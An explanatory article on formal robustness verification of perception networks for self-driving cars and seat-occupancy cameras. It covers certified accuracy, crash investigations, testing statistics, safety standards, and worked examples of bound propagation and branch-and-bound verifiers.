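# Robustness verification of neural networks for self-driving cars and passenger monitoring

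## What it means for a perception network to be robust

Robustness verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a neural network behaves when its input changes. A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, called weights, and training adjusts these weights to fit the function to labeled examples. Self-driving cars use such networks for perception, which turns camera images and other sensor readings into a description of the scene. Carmakers increasingly use similar networks inside the cabin to detect which seats are occupied.

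The usual way to judge a perception network is to run it on images with known labels and count the errors. Verification instead starts from a mathematically described set of images. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) explain in *Testing Between the Test Cases* that a test shows what happened on the chosen inputs, while a proof holds for every input in the set, including those nobody has tested.

### What goes in and what comes out

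The network receives an image as a list of numbers, one for each color channel of each pixel, usually on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness). *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues, 2025) evaluates pedestrian detectors for automated driving that take images of 1024 by 2048 pixels, or about 6.3 million numbers each. The detectors output rectangular boxes, each with a confidence score, and boxes that score below a threshold are discarded. If none of the remaining boxes overlaps a real pedestrian well enough, the detector has missed that person. Feifel and colleagues treat this error, a false negative, as the main one to avoid.

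A network for a cabin camera can have a simpler task, such as classifying what is on each rear seat. *SVIRO* (Dias Da Cruz, Wasenmüller and colleagues, 2020) is a dataset of computer-generated rear-seat images, each divided into one rectangle per seat. Each rectangle has one of seven labels: empty seat, infant in an infant seat, child on a child seat, adult, everyday object, infant seat without a baby, or child seat without a child. A network for this task takes in one rectangle, outputs seven scores, and predicts the label with the highest score.

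The running examples are a road camera with a pedestrian in view and a cabin camera with an adult in the right rear seat. To keep the definitions simple, we assume for now that the road network only scores one patch of the image, with one number for "pedestrian" and one for "background". Real detectors output many boxes, so they need more complex definitions.

### Margin, perturbation set and local robustness

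The network assigns a score s(x, i) to each class i on image x, and y is the correct class. The margin is the correct class's score, s(x, y), minus the highest score among the other classes. If the cabin network sees an adult and scores "adult" at 4.1, "everyday object" at 2.3 and everything else lower, the margin is 1.8. A positive margin means the prediction is correct, and a margin near zero means a small shift in the scores would flip the label.

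The perturbation set B(x) contains all the changed versions of x that the claim is about. A network is locally robust at x if

for every x′ in B(x) and every class i other than y: s(x′, y) > s(x′, i).

Equivalently, the smallest margin in B(x) is positive. The property is called "local" because it concerns only the neighborhood of one image.

This is a special case of a specification, which *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) defines as a condition on the inputs and a condition on the outputs that must hold whenever the input condition does. The output condition need not require the label to stay the same. For a seat-belt reminder, confusing an adult with a child matters much less than reporting an occupied seat as empty, so a sensible specification would require only that the best score among the three "person present" labels beat the best score among the other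 four. In *Verification of the learned model*, Grese and Pasareanu use "targeted robustness" to mean a guarantee that rules out one particular wrong answer. Their example is a classifier of driver reaction times that must never label a fast driver as slow. Such a condition is weaker than full local robustness, so it can hold even where the stronger property fails.

### How far is 2/255?

Most published work defines the perturbation set using a distance between images. The most common choice is the largest change in any pixel value, called the ℓ∞ norm. Under this norm, x′ belongs to the set if none of its pixel values differs from the corresponding value in x by more than a radius ε. The main alternative is Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences.

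Cameras store brightness as whole numbers from 0 to 255, which is where the radius 2/255 comes from. On the 0-to-1 scale, one step is 1/255, so a radius of 2/255 (about 0.008) lets each value move up or down by at most two steps. A stored value of 100, for example, can become anything from 98 to 102. Hardly anyone would notice the difference, but with five options for each of 6.3 million values, the number of distinct stored images within the radius has about 4.4 million digits.

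On the same road image, a Euclidean radius of 1 allows one value to go from black to full brightness, or all 6.3 million values to change together by about a tenth of a brightness step each. A radius is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which distance it refers to and how large the image is. Neither distance corresponds closely to the changes caused by fog or low sun, and Ghalan and colleagues point out that a pixel ball large enough to contain a night-time picture also contains pictures that no camera could form.

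### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an ordinary input with a small, deliberately chosen change, often invisible to a person, that makes the network get it wrong. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) credits the first observation to Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), who reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that they found such an input for every image they tried, on every network they studied. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, 51% of images were still classified correctly under random noise so heavy that the digits were hardly readable, compared with 0% after adversarial changes roughly one-sixteenth as large. Many of the altered images also fooled networks that the researchers had trained separately, so the weakness was not specific to one training run. Szegedy and colleagues pictured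 the failures as "pockets" in the space of images, which random sampling around an example would rarely hit.

### Four measurements that share a name

People measure robustness in at least four different ways, and a network can do well on one measurement and badly on another.

Test accuracy is the share of held-out images that the network classifies correctly. It estimates the error rate on similar images, but it cannot rule out a failure on an image that differs by only two brightness steps from one the network classified correctly.

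Resistance to known attacks, or adversarial accuracy, is the share of images that a network still classifies correctly after a chosen collection of attack programs has searched the perturbation set. A successful attack proves that the network is not robust on that image, but a failed attack does not prove that it is, because another attack might succeed. Many early defenses held up until someone designed an attack specifically against them.

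Average performance under corruption is accuracy on images with added blur, noise, fog or brightness changes. This measure is useful because these changes resemble what a camera encounters on the road. But it averages over a sample of images and corruption strengths, so a high score does not rule out failure on a particular image or at a strength between those tested.

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and that a verifier has proved locally robust at a stated radius. For those images, the proof rules out every misclassification within the perturbation set, including any that known attacks would miss, but it does not cover inputs outside the set.

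*CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) measured three of these on the same networks, using CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Adversarial training here uses attacked images (PGD), and certified training also adjusts the weights to make proofs easier (MTL-IBP).

| Training and radius | Test accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, 2/255 | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% |
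| Certified, 2/255 | 78.82% | 67.69% | 64.41% |
| Adversarial, 8/255 | 78.71% | 35.93% | about 0% |
| Certified, 8/255 | 54.28% | 36.02% | 35.41% |

The true share of robust images lies between the last two columns, since attacks can only overestimate it and proofs can only underestimate it. For the network with certified training at 2/255, that leaves a gap of about three percentage points. For its adversarially trained counterpart, the true share could be almost anywhere between 0% and 72%. The lower figure is about 0% because Mao and colleagues gave the verifier 1,000 seconds per image and it certified none of the first ten, which does not show that the network lacks robustness. Certified training also lowers test accuracy, which reached 91.27% with ordinary training of the same architecture.

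On a version of MNIST with 15 kinds of corruption, Mao and colleagues found that certified training generally gave better results than ordinary training, but failed on changes in brightness, as adversarial training did. Networks with higher certified accuracy did not reliably do better under corruption. A network's certified accuracy at 2/255 therefore does not show how well it will handle bad weather or a sudden change in light, such as when a car drives out of a tunnel into sunlight.

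### What a verifier returns

A verifier takes a network and a specification and returns one of three verdicts: proved, refuted by a counterexample, or inconclusive. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) encodes these as 1, −1 and 0. A counterexample is an input in the perturbation set that violates the specification, such as a slightly altered picture of the adult that the network classifies as "empty seat".

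A verifier is sound if every specification it reports as proved is true. It is complete if, given enough time, it proves or disproves every specification. A safety argument needs soundness because an unsound verifier might report that the cabin network meets its specification even though some image violates it, whereas a sound but incomplete verifier will at worst fail to reach a result.

Sound methods can return "unknown" because they usually compute a cautious lower bound on the margin over the whole set, not its exact minimum. If the bound for the cabin image is 0.4, the true minimum is at least 0.4 and the specification holds. If the bound is −0.3, the true minimum may be negative, or it may be positive and the bound loose. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) describes the standard remedy, branch and bound, which splits the problem into smaller pieces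 and can make an incomplete method complete. However, this can take a long time. Deciding local robustness is NP-hard, as *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes, so no known method stays fast in the worst case as networks grow. A complete verifier with a time limit therefore also returns "unknown" quite often.

The scoring rules of the field's annual competition suggest that specialists consider a wrong verdict much worse than an inconclusive one. According to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, a tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a correct counterexample, gets nothing for "unknown" or running out of time, and loses 150 points for a wrong result. The organizers check a counterexample by running the network on the submitted input and looking at the output.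 When two tools disagree, the one that claims a violation has to produce a valid counterexample. There is no equally quick check for a claimed proof, so confidence in it depends on the soundness of the program that found it.

### What a certificate is about

A certificate is a proof or, with some methods, a statistical guarantee that a specification holds. It is not a regulator's approval. It applies only to one trained network and a mathematically defined set of inputs.

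The set surrounds an image that someone has already collected. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* states that certificates around a collection of test images give no guarantee around images outside it. Researchers cannot yet prove robustness around every possible input, which they call global robustness, for networks as large as those that local methods can handle. A thousand certified pictures of pedestrians therefore provide only statistical evidence about the next pedestrian, like any other test result.

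In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small MNIST classifiers that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made in training. Test accuracy was nearly identical, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. They then tried to certify 100 images per network at a radius of 0.007, slightly under 2/255. The average success rate was 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points. Ten seeds are few, and because each proof was limited to five minutes, some of the spread may reflect how hard the networks were to verify rather than how robust they were. Still, retraining a network voids its certificates, even if the data and settings stay the same.

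A robustness proof may also not hold for the network once it runs on a chip. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) show in *No Soundness in the Real World* that current proofs treat the network as a function on exact real numbers, while deployed hardware rounds at every step and may add numbers in a varying order. They planted backdoors in networks that behaved properly in theory but misbehaved on particular hardware, and every verifier they tested missed the backdoors. Without sabotage, the differences between theory and hardware may be small, but the proofs do not strictly cover them.

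Finally, a certificate does not establish that the network's original output was right. Le and Cao, like Szász and colleagues, define robustness as agreement with the network's own output on the unchanged image. Under that definition, a cabin network that mistakes the adult for an empty seat can be certified as robust if it makes the same mistake across the entire set. Certified accuracy excludes such cases by comparing the output with the reference label, but reference labels have errors too. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025), in *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, rechecked the pedestrians in KITTI, a widely used set of street scenes, and put missing or inaccurate labels at 18% or more. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) re-annotated KITTI more broadly and raised the number of labeled objects of all kinds by 60%. Most of the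 added objects were small, partly hidden or in regions that the original annotators had deliberately skipped. The missing labels came to 2.4% of the original total when counting only objects at least 40 pixels high on which the annotators largely agreed. If a pedestrian has no label, a network that outputs "background" is counted as correct, and a verifier can certify that wrong output as robust.

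A label that is correct for the original image may be wrong for other images in the perturbation set. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) reports that some images inside provably robust regions had a different true class from the original, while the network's output was unchanged. A radius of 2/255 is too small to change the true class of a bright, sharp photograph, but it may be large enough at night. If a dark coat is only four brightness steps lighter than the road behind it, the perturbation set includes an image in which coat and road are the same shade, and the specification still requires the network to output "pedestrian".

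## Why testing alone may not be enough for driving perception

The case for certifying a perception network rests on three premises:

1. Perception errors cause serious harm on the road.
2. Driving and testing cannot cover the conditions that a car will meet.
3. A proof over a continuous set of inputs adds evidence that testing cannot.

A reader can accept that perception errors kill people and that testing is incomplete, and still doubt that proofs about how a network behaves on images are the right response.

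### Crashes in which perception failed

On the night of March 18, 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed how the software classified her. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

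| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
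| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the label changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, so it predicted that a woman walking across the road would stay where she was. The car still had enough time to stop 2.6 seconds before impact, when it was about 50 meters away from her. Based on its recorded speed, it needed roughly 42 meters to stop within the system's own braking limits. When the software finally predicted a collision, it held back braking for one second, a delay Uber had added to avoid reacting to false alarms. It then sounded an alert and planned only a gentle slowdown. The car was traveling at 39 mph when it hit her.

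The NTSB named the operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause, and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking. Perception was one failure among several, and a certificate that the label stays constant would not have prevented the crash, because whenever the software kept the label "vehicle" or "bicycle" for more than a moment, it predicted that Herzberg would travel along the next lane. The NTSB also found that the design made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, which is a gap in the specification. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes. According to Fortune (2019), the company told investigators that the revised software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

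The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety, is investigating reduced-visibility crashes involving Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a driver-assistance system that relies only on cameras to see the road. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system did not detect conditions such as glare or airborne dust, or did not warn the driver until immediately before impact. In some cases it also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla found that a later update might have affected three of the nine crashes. In March 2026 the agency moved the case to an engineering analysis, which it estimates covers 3.2 million vehicles (NHTSA, 2026). It has not established a defect. In July, NHTSA still called the defect "alleged"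 in its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) and asked Tesla how far away the system can detect and classify objects in fog, smoke and glare.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, recalled 3,791 vehicles in May 2026 because they might slow for standing water on faster roads without stopping. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) reports that the car failed after detecting the water, so the error seems to lie in how it responded. Waymo issued a second recall within about a month, covering nearly 4,000 vehicles according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch*. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that in this case cars had driven past ramp-closure signs.

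*Certified Perception for Autonomous Cars*, by Guajardo, Bryan and colleagues, cites a broader study of nearly 160,000 disengagements, in which an automated system stops driving and a person takes over. Perception errors directly caused 21% of them. Perception may have played an indirect part in another 53%, but that group includes problems with planning, control, weather and road conditions, so 21% is the safer figure. Most disengagements do not involve a crash. The evidence shows that perception errors contribute to serious harm, but not how much of that harm a more robust network would prevent.

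### How many kilometers would be enough?

Ghalan and colleagues cite a widely used estimate by Wachenfeld and Winner (2016). If human drivers on an interstate highway have one fatal accident per 662 million km, testers would have to drive an automated car about 6.62 billion km to show at 5% significance that it is safer. At that significance level, a car no safer than human drivers would pass the test at most 5% of the time.

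A simple model in which fatal accidents occur independently and at a constant rate per kilometer gives a figure of about this size. In 6.62 billion km, a car exactly as dangerous as the average human driver would have ten fatal accidents on average, with about a 3% chance of four or fewer. Testers could therefore accept any car that has at most four. A car twice as safe as human drivers would average five and pass only 44% of the time.

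The required distance is shorter if the car has no fatal accident at all. At the human rate, the probability of driving d kilometers without one is

P(no fatal accident) = e^(−d / 662 million),

which falls to 5% at about 2 billion km. A fleet of 3,791 cars, the number in Waymo's May recall, would need about five years to cover that distance if each car drove 100,000 km a year. It would need more than 17 years to drive 6.62 billion km.

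These totals depend on the baseline. Guajardo and colleagues put the human average at 100 million miles (161 million km) between fatal accidents. At that rate, the same hypothetical fleet could reach the target for accident-free driving in about 15 months. Driving could therefore supply the evidence, but a company would first have to put thousands of cars on the road, and the people around them would bear the risk while the data accumulated. Counting injuries or minor collisions as well as deaths would give an answer sooner, but that answer would apply to fatal accidents only if a lower rate of minor collisions also means a lower rate of fatal ones.

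The model also assumes that the kilometers driven resemble those the car will drive later. A billion dry kilometers in Phoenix would provide little information about driving in snow in Chicago. And it assumes that the car stays the same. Companies often update their software, and strictly speaking, the count of kilometers restarts with each update. Retraining also voids certificates, as the first section explained, but rerunning a verifier takes computing time rather than years of driving.

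### What 10,000 correct images show

The same reasoning applies to a set of test images. If a network fails on a share p of all images and testers draw n of them independently, the probability of seeing no failure is (1 − p)^n. For n = 10,000, this probability is 5% when p is about 0.0003. A tester who sees no failures in 10,000 images can therefore state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3 in 10,000.

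For a camera recording 30 images a second, a failure rate of 3 in 10,000 would still allow one failure every 111 seconds on average. A single failure may do no harm, because the system combines many images, but failures caused by fog or a low sun tend to come in runs. Because conditions often persist from one frame to the next, consecutive video frames are also not independent tests. Ten thousand frames amount to less than six minutes of driving, and if they all show the same empty street, they provide little more evidence than one frame.

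The bound also applies to the average over all images, not to any particular scene. Suppose that one image in 100,000 shows a person in a dark coat crossing an unlit road, and that the network misses the person every time. These misses add only 1 in 100,000 to the overall failure rate, far below what the test can detect. A random sample of 10,000 images has a 90% chance of containing no such scene. Most developers deliberately collect more scenes like this, but they have to think of them first.

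### What a proof adds to a finite set of tests

If engineers add fog to a picture of a pedestrian and test eleven strengths, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, the network could detect the pedestrian every time and still fail between strengths of 0.41 and 0.44. Steps of 0.01 would reveal that failure but might miss a narrower one, and the number of tests multiplies when fog, brightness and camera angle vary together. Ghalan and colleagues found a version of this problem in a simulated steering network whose worst response came at an intermediate fog strength.

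If engineers knew how fast the network's score could change with fog strength, a few tests would be enough to cover the strengths between them. For example, if the score is known to change slowly and is well above the threshold at strength 0.4, it cannot fall below the threshold by 0.5. A verifier computes such limits from the network's weights, so its guarantee covers every strength. Without such a limit, no number of separate tests can provide that guarantee. In this narrow sense, testing alone is not enough, and nobody seriously disputes that.

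The dispute is about how much the extra evidence from a proof is worth. A correct proof can make very little difference to safety if failures within the stated set of inputs are rare or don't lead to crashes.

### Does the proof address the failures that matter?

One objection to verification is that much of the work on robustness grew out of adversarial examples, yet deliberate attacks on road vehicles are rare outside laboratories. None of the crashes and recalls described above involved an attacker. Supporters reply that a certificate covers every input in its set, whether an attacker, a dirty lens or chance produces it. That is correct, but Szegedy and colleagues found that random changes rarely hit the inputs that fool a network, and natural disturbances are not chosen to fool it. A guarantee against the worst pixel pattern may therefore be much stronger than ordinary driving requires.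 The reply is more convincing for sets such as all fog strengths up to a limit, because a car could plausibly meet any of them.

Another objection is that most serious failures come from unfamiliar scenes, not from small changes to familiar ones. The recent cases mostly support this, since no small change to an ordinary picture of a road turns it into a flooded road or a closed ramp. The Tesla investigation is different because glare and dust vary continuously and can degrade a scene that the system would otherwise handle. Even there, the regulator's main concern is whether the system detects that its cameras have become unreliable. Engineers could write a specification for that, such as "above this level of glare, the system must warn the driver", but it would differ from the usual requirement that a label stay constant.

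Guajardo and colleagues press a related point. They consider the networks in self-driving cars unlikely ever to be verifiable, partly because nobody can write down the correct output for every possible image. They propose a small monitor that checks each decision while the car is driving. The controller has to support its view of the scene with signed readings from lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The monitor tests whether

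- the points assigned to each object lie close together and move at compatible speeds,
- the readings leave no gaps in the area ahead,
- surfaces labeled as ground are at ground height,
- every object is farther away than the car's stopping distance.

In a simulated scene based on the Tempe crash, the monitor detected that the bicycle was too close for the car's speed and would have triggered emergency braking. The method does not depend on a correct label, which would have mattered in Tempe. However, it does not yet account for sensor noise, and surfaces at steep angles can make it reject a real object. The evidence comes from a few simulated scenes.

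Engineers could put the same effort into adding a second kind of sensor or studying fleet data, and both can help with failures that no one has specified in advance. In its July letter, NHTSA asks Tesla for everything related to an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to the limits of a system without radar. But extra sensors don't prevent every failure. Uber's car had cameras, radar and lidar, and its software still misinterpreted what they detected. Fleet data reveals a problem only after cars have encountered it, and the first fix may not be enough. The Dallas Observer's *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety* reports that Waymo paused service in six cities after two of its cars stopped in floodwater in Atlanta. Waymo had updated the software and added weather restrictions about a month earlier.

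Neither Ghalan and colleagues nor Guajardo and colleagues compare safety gained per unit of effort. Based on the cases above, a second sensor and automatic emergency braking look like better first steps than pixel-level certificates. Verification makes more sense as an addition to these measures, for failures that the same network might repeat in every car of a fleet.

### What the safety standards require

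Four documents shape how manufacturers argue that an automated vehicle is safe. They differ mainly in the kind of hazard they address.

| Document | Hazard or subject | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Electrical and electronic faults | Analyze the hazards, rate their risk, and develop and check each part with matching rigor |
| ISO 21448 | Hazards that arise when nothing has broken | Find the conditions that trigger unsafe behavior and reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level |
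| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety of AI components in road vehicles | Set safety requirements for the AI component, control its data and training, and argue that it meets them |
| UL 4600 | Safety of the whole autonomous product | Build a safety case, have it assessed independently, and keep it current |

If a network misses a pedestrian in fog while running as designed, the problem falls mainly under ISO 21448. ISO 26262 is based on the assumption that engineers can list the ways a component can fail. Ghalan and colleagues note that end-to-end networks, which turn images directly into driving commands, fit this assumption poorly.

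None of the four requires a formal proof of a neural network. ISO 26262 recommends formal verification as one of several methods for checking software units at its two highest risk levels, but that recommendation was written for conventional code. A manufacturer may offer a robustness certificate as evidence under any of the four, but may also comply without one.

### The UN regulation and the EU AI Act

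The main UN forum for vehicle rules adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on June 24, 2026, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. It comes in two versions, a UN Regulation for countries that recognize each other's vehicle approvals and a global technical regulation that countries can write into their own law.

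In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month, but the formal notice from the United Nations (2026) sets out a slower process for the UN Regulation. Under the notice, dated July 30, the draft counts as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object. The regulation is therefore not in force as of October 2026, and the earliest likely date is the end of January 2027.

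Under the rules, an automated system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver. Manufacturers must have an audited safety management system, show that their simulators are credible, and monitor their vehicles after release. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes the required validation as a mix of virtual, track and real-world testing, documented in a safety case. The list does not include formal proof. According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the January draft set no single performance threshold, which leaves manufacturers considerable freedom to choose their evidence.

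The EU's AI Act (2024) applies to vehicles only indirectly. It classifies an AI system as high-risk if the system is a safety component of a product that needs outside approval under certain EU laws, including those on motor vehicles. But it exempts vehicles from most of the duties that normally follow. Instead, the European Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules. Those requirements include appropriate accuracy and robustness and, where appropriate, measures against adversarial examples, but they do not include a mathematical proof. Euro NCAP, which rates new cars for consumers, sets separate requirements for the cabin.

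### Where a certificate fits in a safety case

Sidley defines a safety case as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough to enter the market. The argument breaks a broad claim into narrower ones until each can be supported with evidence. For a driverless shuttle, the broad claim might be that it poses no unreasonable risk on its approved routes at up to 30 km/h. One narrower claim would be that the shuttle detects pedestrians in fog early enough to stop.

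A certificate could support part of that claim: for a given picture, no fog strength up to a stated limit makes the network miss the pedestrian. The safety case would still need evidence that

- the pictures represent the shuttle's routes,
- the mathematical fog resembles real fog,
- the labels are correct,
- the network on the vehicle behaves like the one in the proof,
- the shuttle brakes in time once it detects someone.

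Ghalan and colleagues accept this limited role and describe formal verification as one part of a safety case, not a substitute for it.

Verification also still relies on sampling. Suppose engineers draw 3,000 pedestrian scenes independently from the shuttle's routes and the verifier certifies every one. By the same calculation as for the test images, they can be 95% confident that at least 99.9% of scenes from those routes would receive a certificate. Testing the same 3,000 pictures without fog would support an equally precise claim about clear weather. The certificates extend that claim to every fog strength in the set, but they don't increase the number of scenes sampled.

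In practice, the verifier will fail to certify some scenes. If it certifies 2,800 of the 3,000, engineers have to examine the other 200. Where it returns a counterexample, they can inspect the image, retrain the network, or lower the shuttle's permitted speed in fog. Where it returns "unknown", they can run the verifier for longer or fall back on testing. The safety case should state which scenes are supported only by test evidence.

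## How a verifier proves or refutes a property

A network with two inputs is small enough to verify by hand. Let x1 and x2 be the brightness of two pixels on the 0-to-1 scale, and let the margin be

m = ReLU(x1 − x2) − ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) + 0.15.

ReLU (rectified linear unit) leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative number into zero. Most networks that verifiers handle alternate between weighted sums and a simple function like ReLU. The two weighted sums here are a = x1 − x2 and b = x1 + x2 − 1.

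The original image has x1 = 0.6 and x2 = 0.4, which gives a margin m of 0.35. Each pixel value may change by up to 0.1, so x1 lies between 0.5 and 0.7, and x2 between 0.3 and 0.5. The network is locally robust at this image if m is positive for all values of x1 and x2 in these ranges.

### Interval bounds

The simplest form of bound propagation replaces each number with a range. To find the lowest value of a weighted sum, the verifier takes the lowest value of every input with a positive weight and the highest value of every input with a negative weight. This puts a between 0 and 0.4, and b between −0.2 and 0.2. After the ReLUs, the ranges are 0 to 0.4 and 0 to 0.2, so the margin is at least

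0 − 0.2 + 0.15 = −0.05.

The bound is negative, so the verdict is "unknown".

The bound is loose because it combines two extremes that cannot occur together. The sum a reaches 0 only when both pixels are at 0.5, while b reaches 0.2 only when x1 is at 0.7. Interval arithmetic treats the two sums as independent, even though both depend on the same pixels. In a deep network this recurs at every layer, and the ranges often become too wide to prove anything. But the method is fast, because computing the ranges takes little more work than running the network twice.

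### Linear bounds

CROWN, a method from 2018, keeps track of the pixels by bounding each ReLU with straight lines. In the example, a is never negative, so ReLU(a) is simply a. Specialists call such a ReLU stable. The ReLU of b is unstable, because b can be negative or positive. Between −0.2 and 0.2, ReLU(b) never rises above the straight line that joins its two end values:

ReLU(b) ≤ 0.5b + 0.1.

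Putting this line into the formula for the margin gives

m ≥ (x1 − x2) − 0.5(x1 + x2 − 1) − 0.1 + 0.15 = 0.5x1 − 1.5x2 + 0.55.

The right-hand side is smallest when both pixels are at 0.5, where it equals 0.05. The margin is therefore positive on the whole set, which proves the property. This bound is tighter than the interval bound because x1 increases both sums, and these effects partly cancel.

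An unstable ReLU has an input z that ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u. The line u(z − l)/(u − l) bounds the ReLU from above, and any line αz with α from 0 to 1 bounds it from below. The verifier starts at the output and replaces each ReLU with one of its lines, layer by layer, until it has a bound on the output that depends only on the pixels.

Every choice of α gives a valid bound, but some bounds are tighter. CROWN picks α by a fixed rule, usually 1 if u is larger than −l and 0 otherwise. Its optimized form, alpha-CROWN, adjusts α step by step to raise the bound. In the example, if each pixel may move by 0.12, a can fall to −0.04, so both ReLUs are unstable. The fixed rule sets α = 1 for ReLU(a) and gives a lower bound of −0.01, which is inconclusive. Setting α = 0.5 raises the bound to 0.01 and proves the property.

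### Branch and bound

At a radius of 0.15, even the best slope gives only −0.05. The verifier can then split the problem according to the sign of b:

- If b ≤ 0, ReLU(b) is 0, so m is at least 0.15.
- If b ≥ 0, ReLU(b) is b. Since ReLU(a) is never less than a, m is at least a − b + 0.15 = 1.15 − 2x2. The largest allowed x2 is 0.55, so m is at least 0.05.

Both cases are positive, so the proof is complete without splitting the ReLU of a. At the original radius of 0.1, the same split gives the exact minimum of 0.15, whereas the linear bound gave 0.05.

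| Radius | Interval bound | Linear bound, fixed slope | Linear bound, best slope | Exact minimum | What settles the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.15 | Linear bound |
| 0.12 | −0.09 | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 | Better slope |
| 0.15 | −0.15 | −0.10 | −0.05 | 0.05 | One split |
| 0.20 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.15 | −0.05 | Counterexample |

Branch and bound repeats this procedure on large networks. It picks an unstable ReLU, splits it into two cases, computes a bound for each, and drops every case whose bound is positive. It then splits the remaining cases again. Each split adds a condition on the pixels, such as x1 + x2 ≥ 1. Beta-CROWN includes these conditions in the bound computation, which lets a graphics processor work on many cases at once. Some tools split the range of an input instead, which works well when a network has few inputs.

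### Finding a counterexample

At a radius of 0.2, both pixels can equal 0.6. Then a = 0 and b = 0.2, so m = −0.05 and the property is false.

Many verifiers look for a counterexample before they attempt a proof. The usual method, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly changes the pixels in the direction that lowers the margin fastest, while keeping them inside the allowed range. PGD can fail on this network. Starting from the original image, it lowers x1 and raises x2 by equal amounts, which leaves b at 0 and reduces the margin from 0.35 to 0.15. There, most software computes a slope of zero for both ReLUs, and the search stops. If PGD starts from x1 = 0.62 and x2 = 0.5, it raises x2 to 0.6 and finds a counterexample with a margin of −0.05.

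Attack programs therefore restart from many random points. For one competition benchmark, the developers of alpha-beta-CROWN, a verifier that combines the methods above, used 1,000 restarts per image to remove images with easily found counterexamples.

### SMT and mixed-integer solvers

Another family of methods uses a general solver to check whether the set contains a point where m ≤ 0. If the solver shows that there is none, the property holds.

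Reluplex, from 2017, and its successor Marabou are satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers, which combine logical case analysis with a solver for a particular kind of mathematics, here linear arithmetic. Reluplex first looks for values that satisfy every condition except the link between each ReLU's input and output, then repairs any ReLU whose output doesn't match its input. If the same ReLU keeps needing repair, Reluplex splits it into its two cases. NeuralSAT, a newer tool, also records combinations of cases it has found to be impossible, so that it can skip every later case containing them.

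Mixed-integer programming gives each unstable ReLU a switch d that must be 0 or 1. In the example at radius 0.1, let f stand for ReLU(b). The conditions are

f ≥ 0, f ≥ b, f ≤ 0.2d, f ≤ b + 0.2(1 − d).

With d = 0 they force f to be 0, and with d = 1 they force f to equal b. Optimization software then looks for the smallest margin. It usually begins by letting d take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the largest possible f 0.5b + 0.1. This is CROWN's upper line, so it gives the same bound of 0.05. Trying d = 0 and d = 1 separately raises the bound to 0.15.

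### Why the worst case is exponential

A network with k unstable ReLUs has up to 2^k combinations of cases. Thirty unstable ReLUs give about a billion combinations. At a thousandth of a second each, checking them all would take about 12 days, and with 40 unstable ReLUs it would take about 35 years. Branch and bound usually avoids checking most combinations, because one good bound can rule out millions of them. But no known method avoids this exponential growth on every network. A larger radius typically increases the number of combinations, since more sums can then be either negative or positive.

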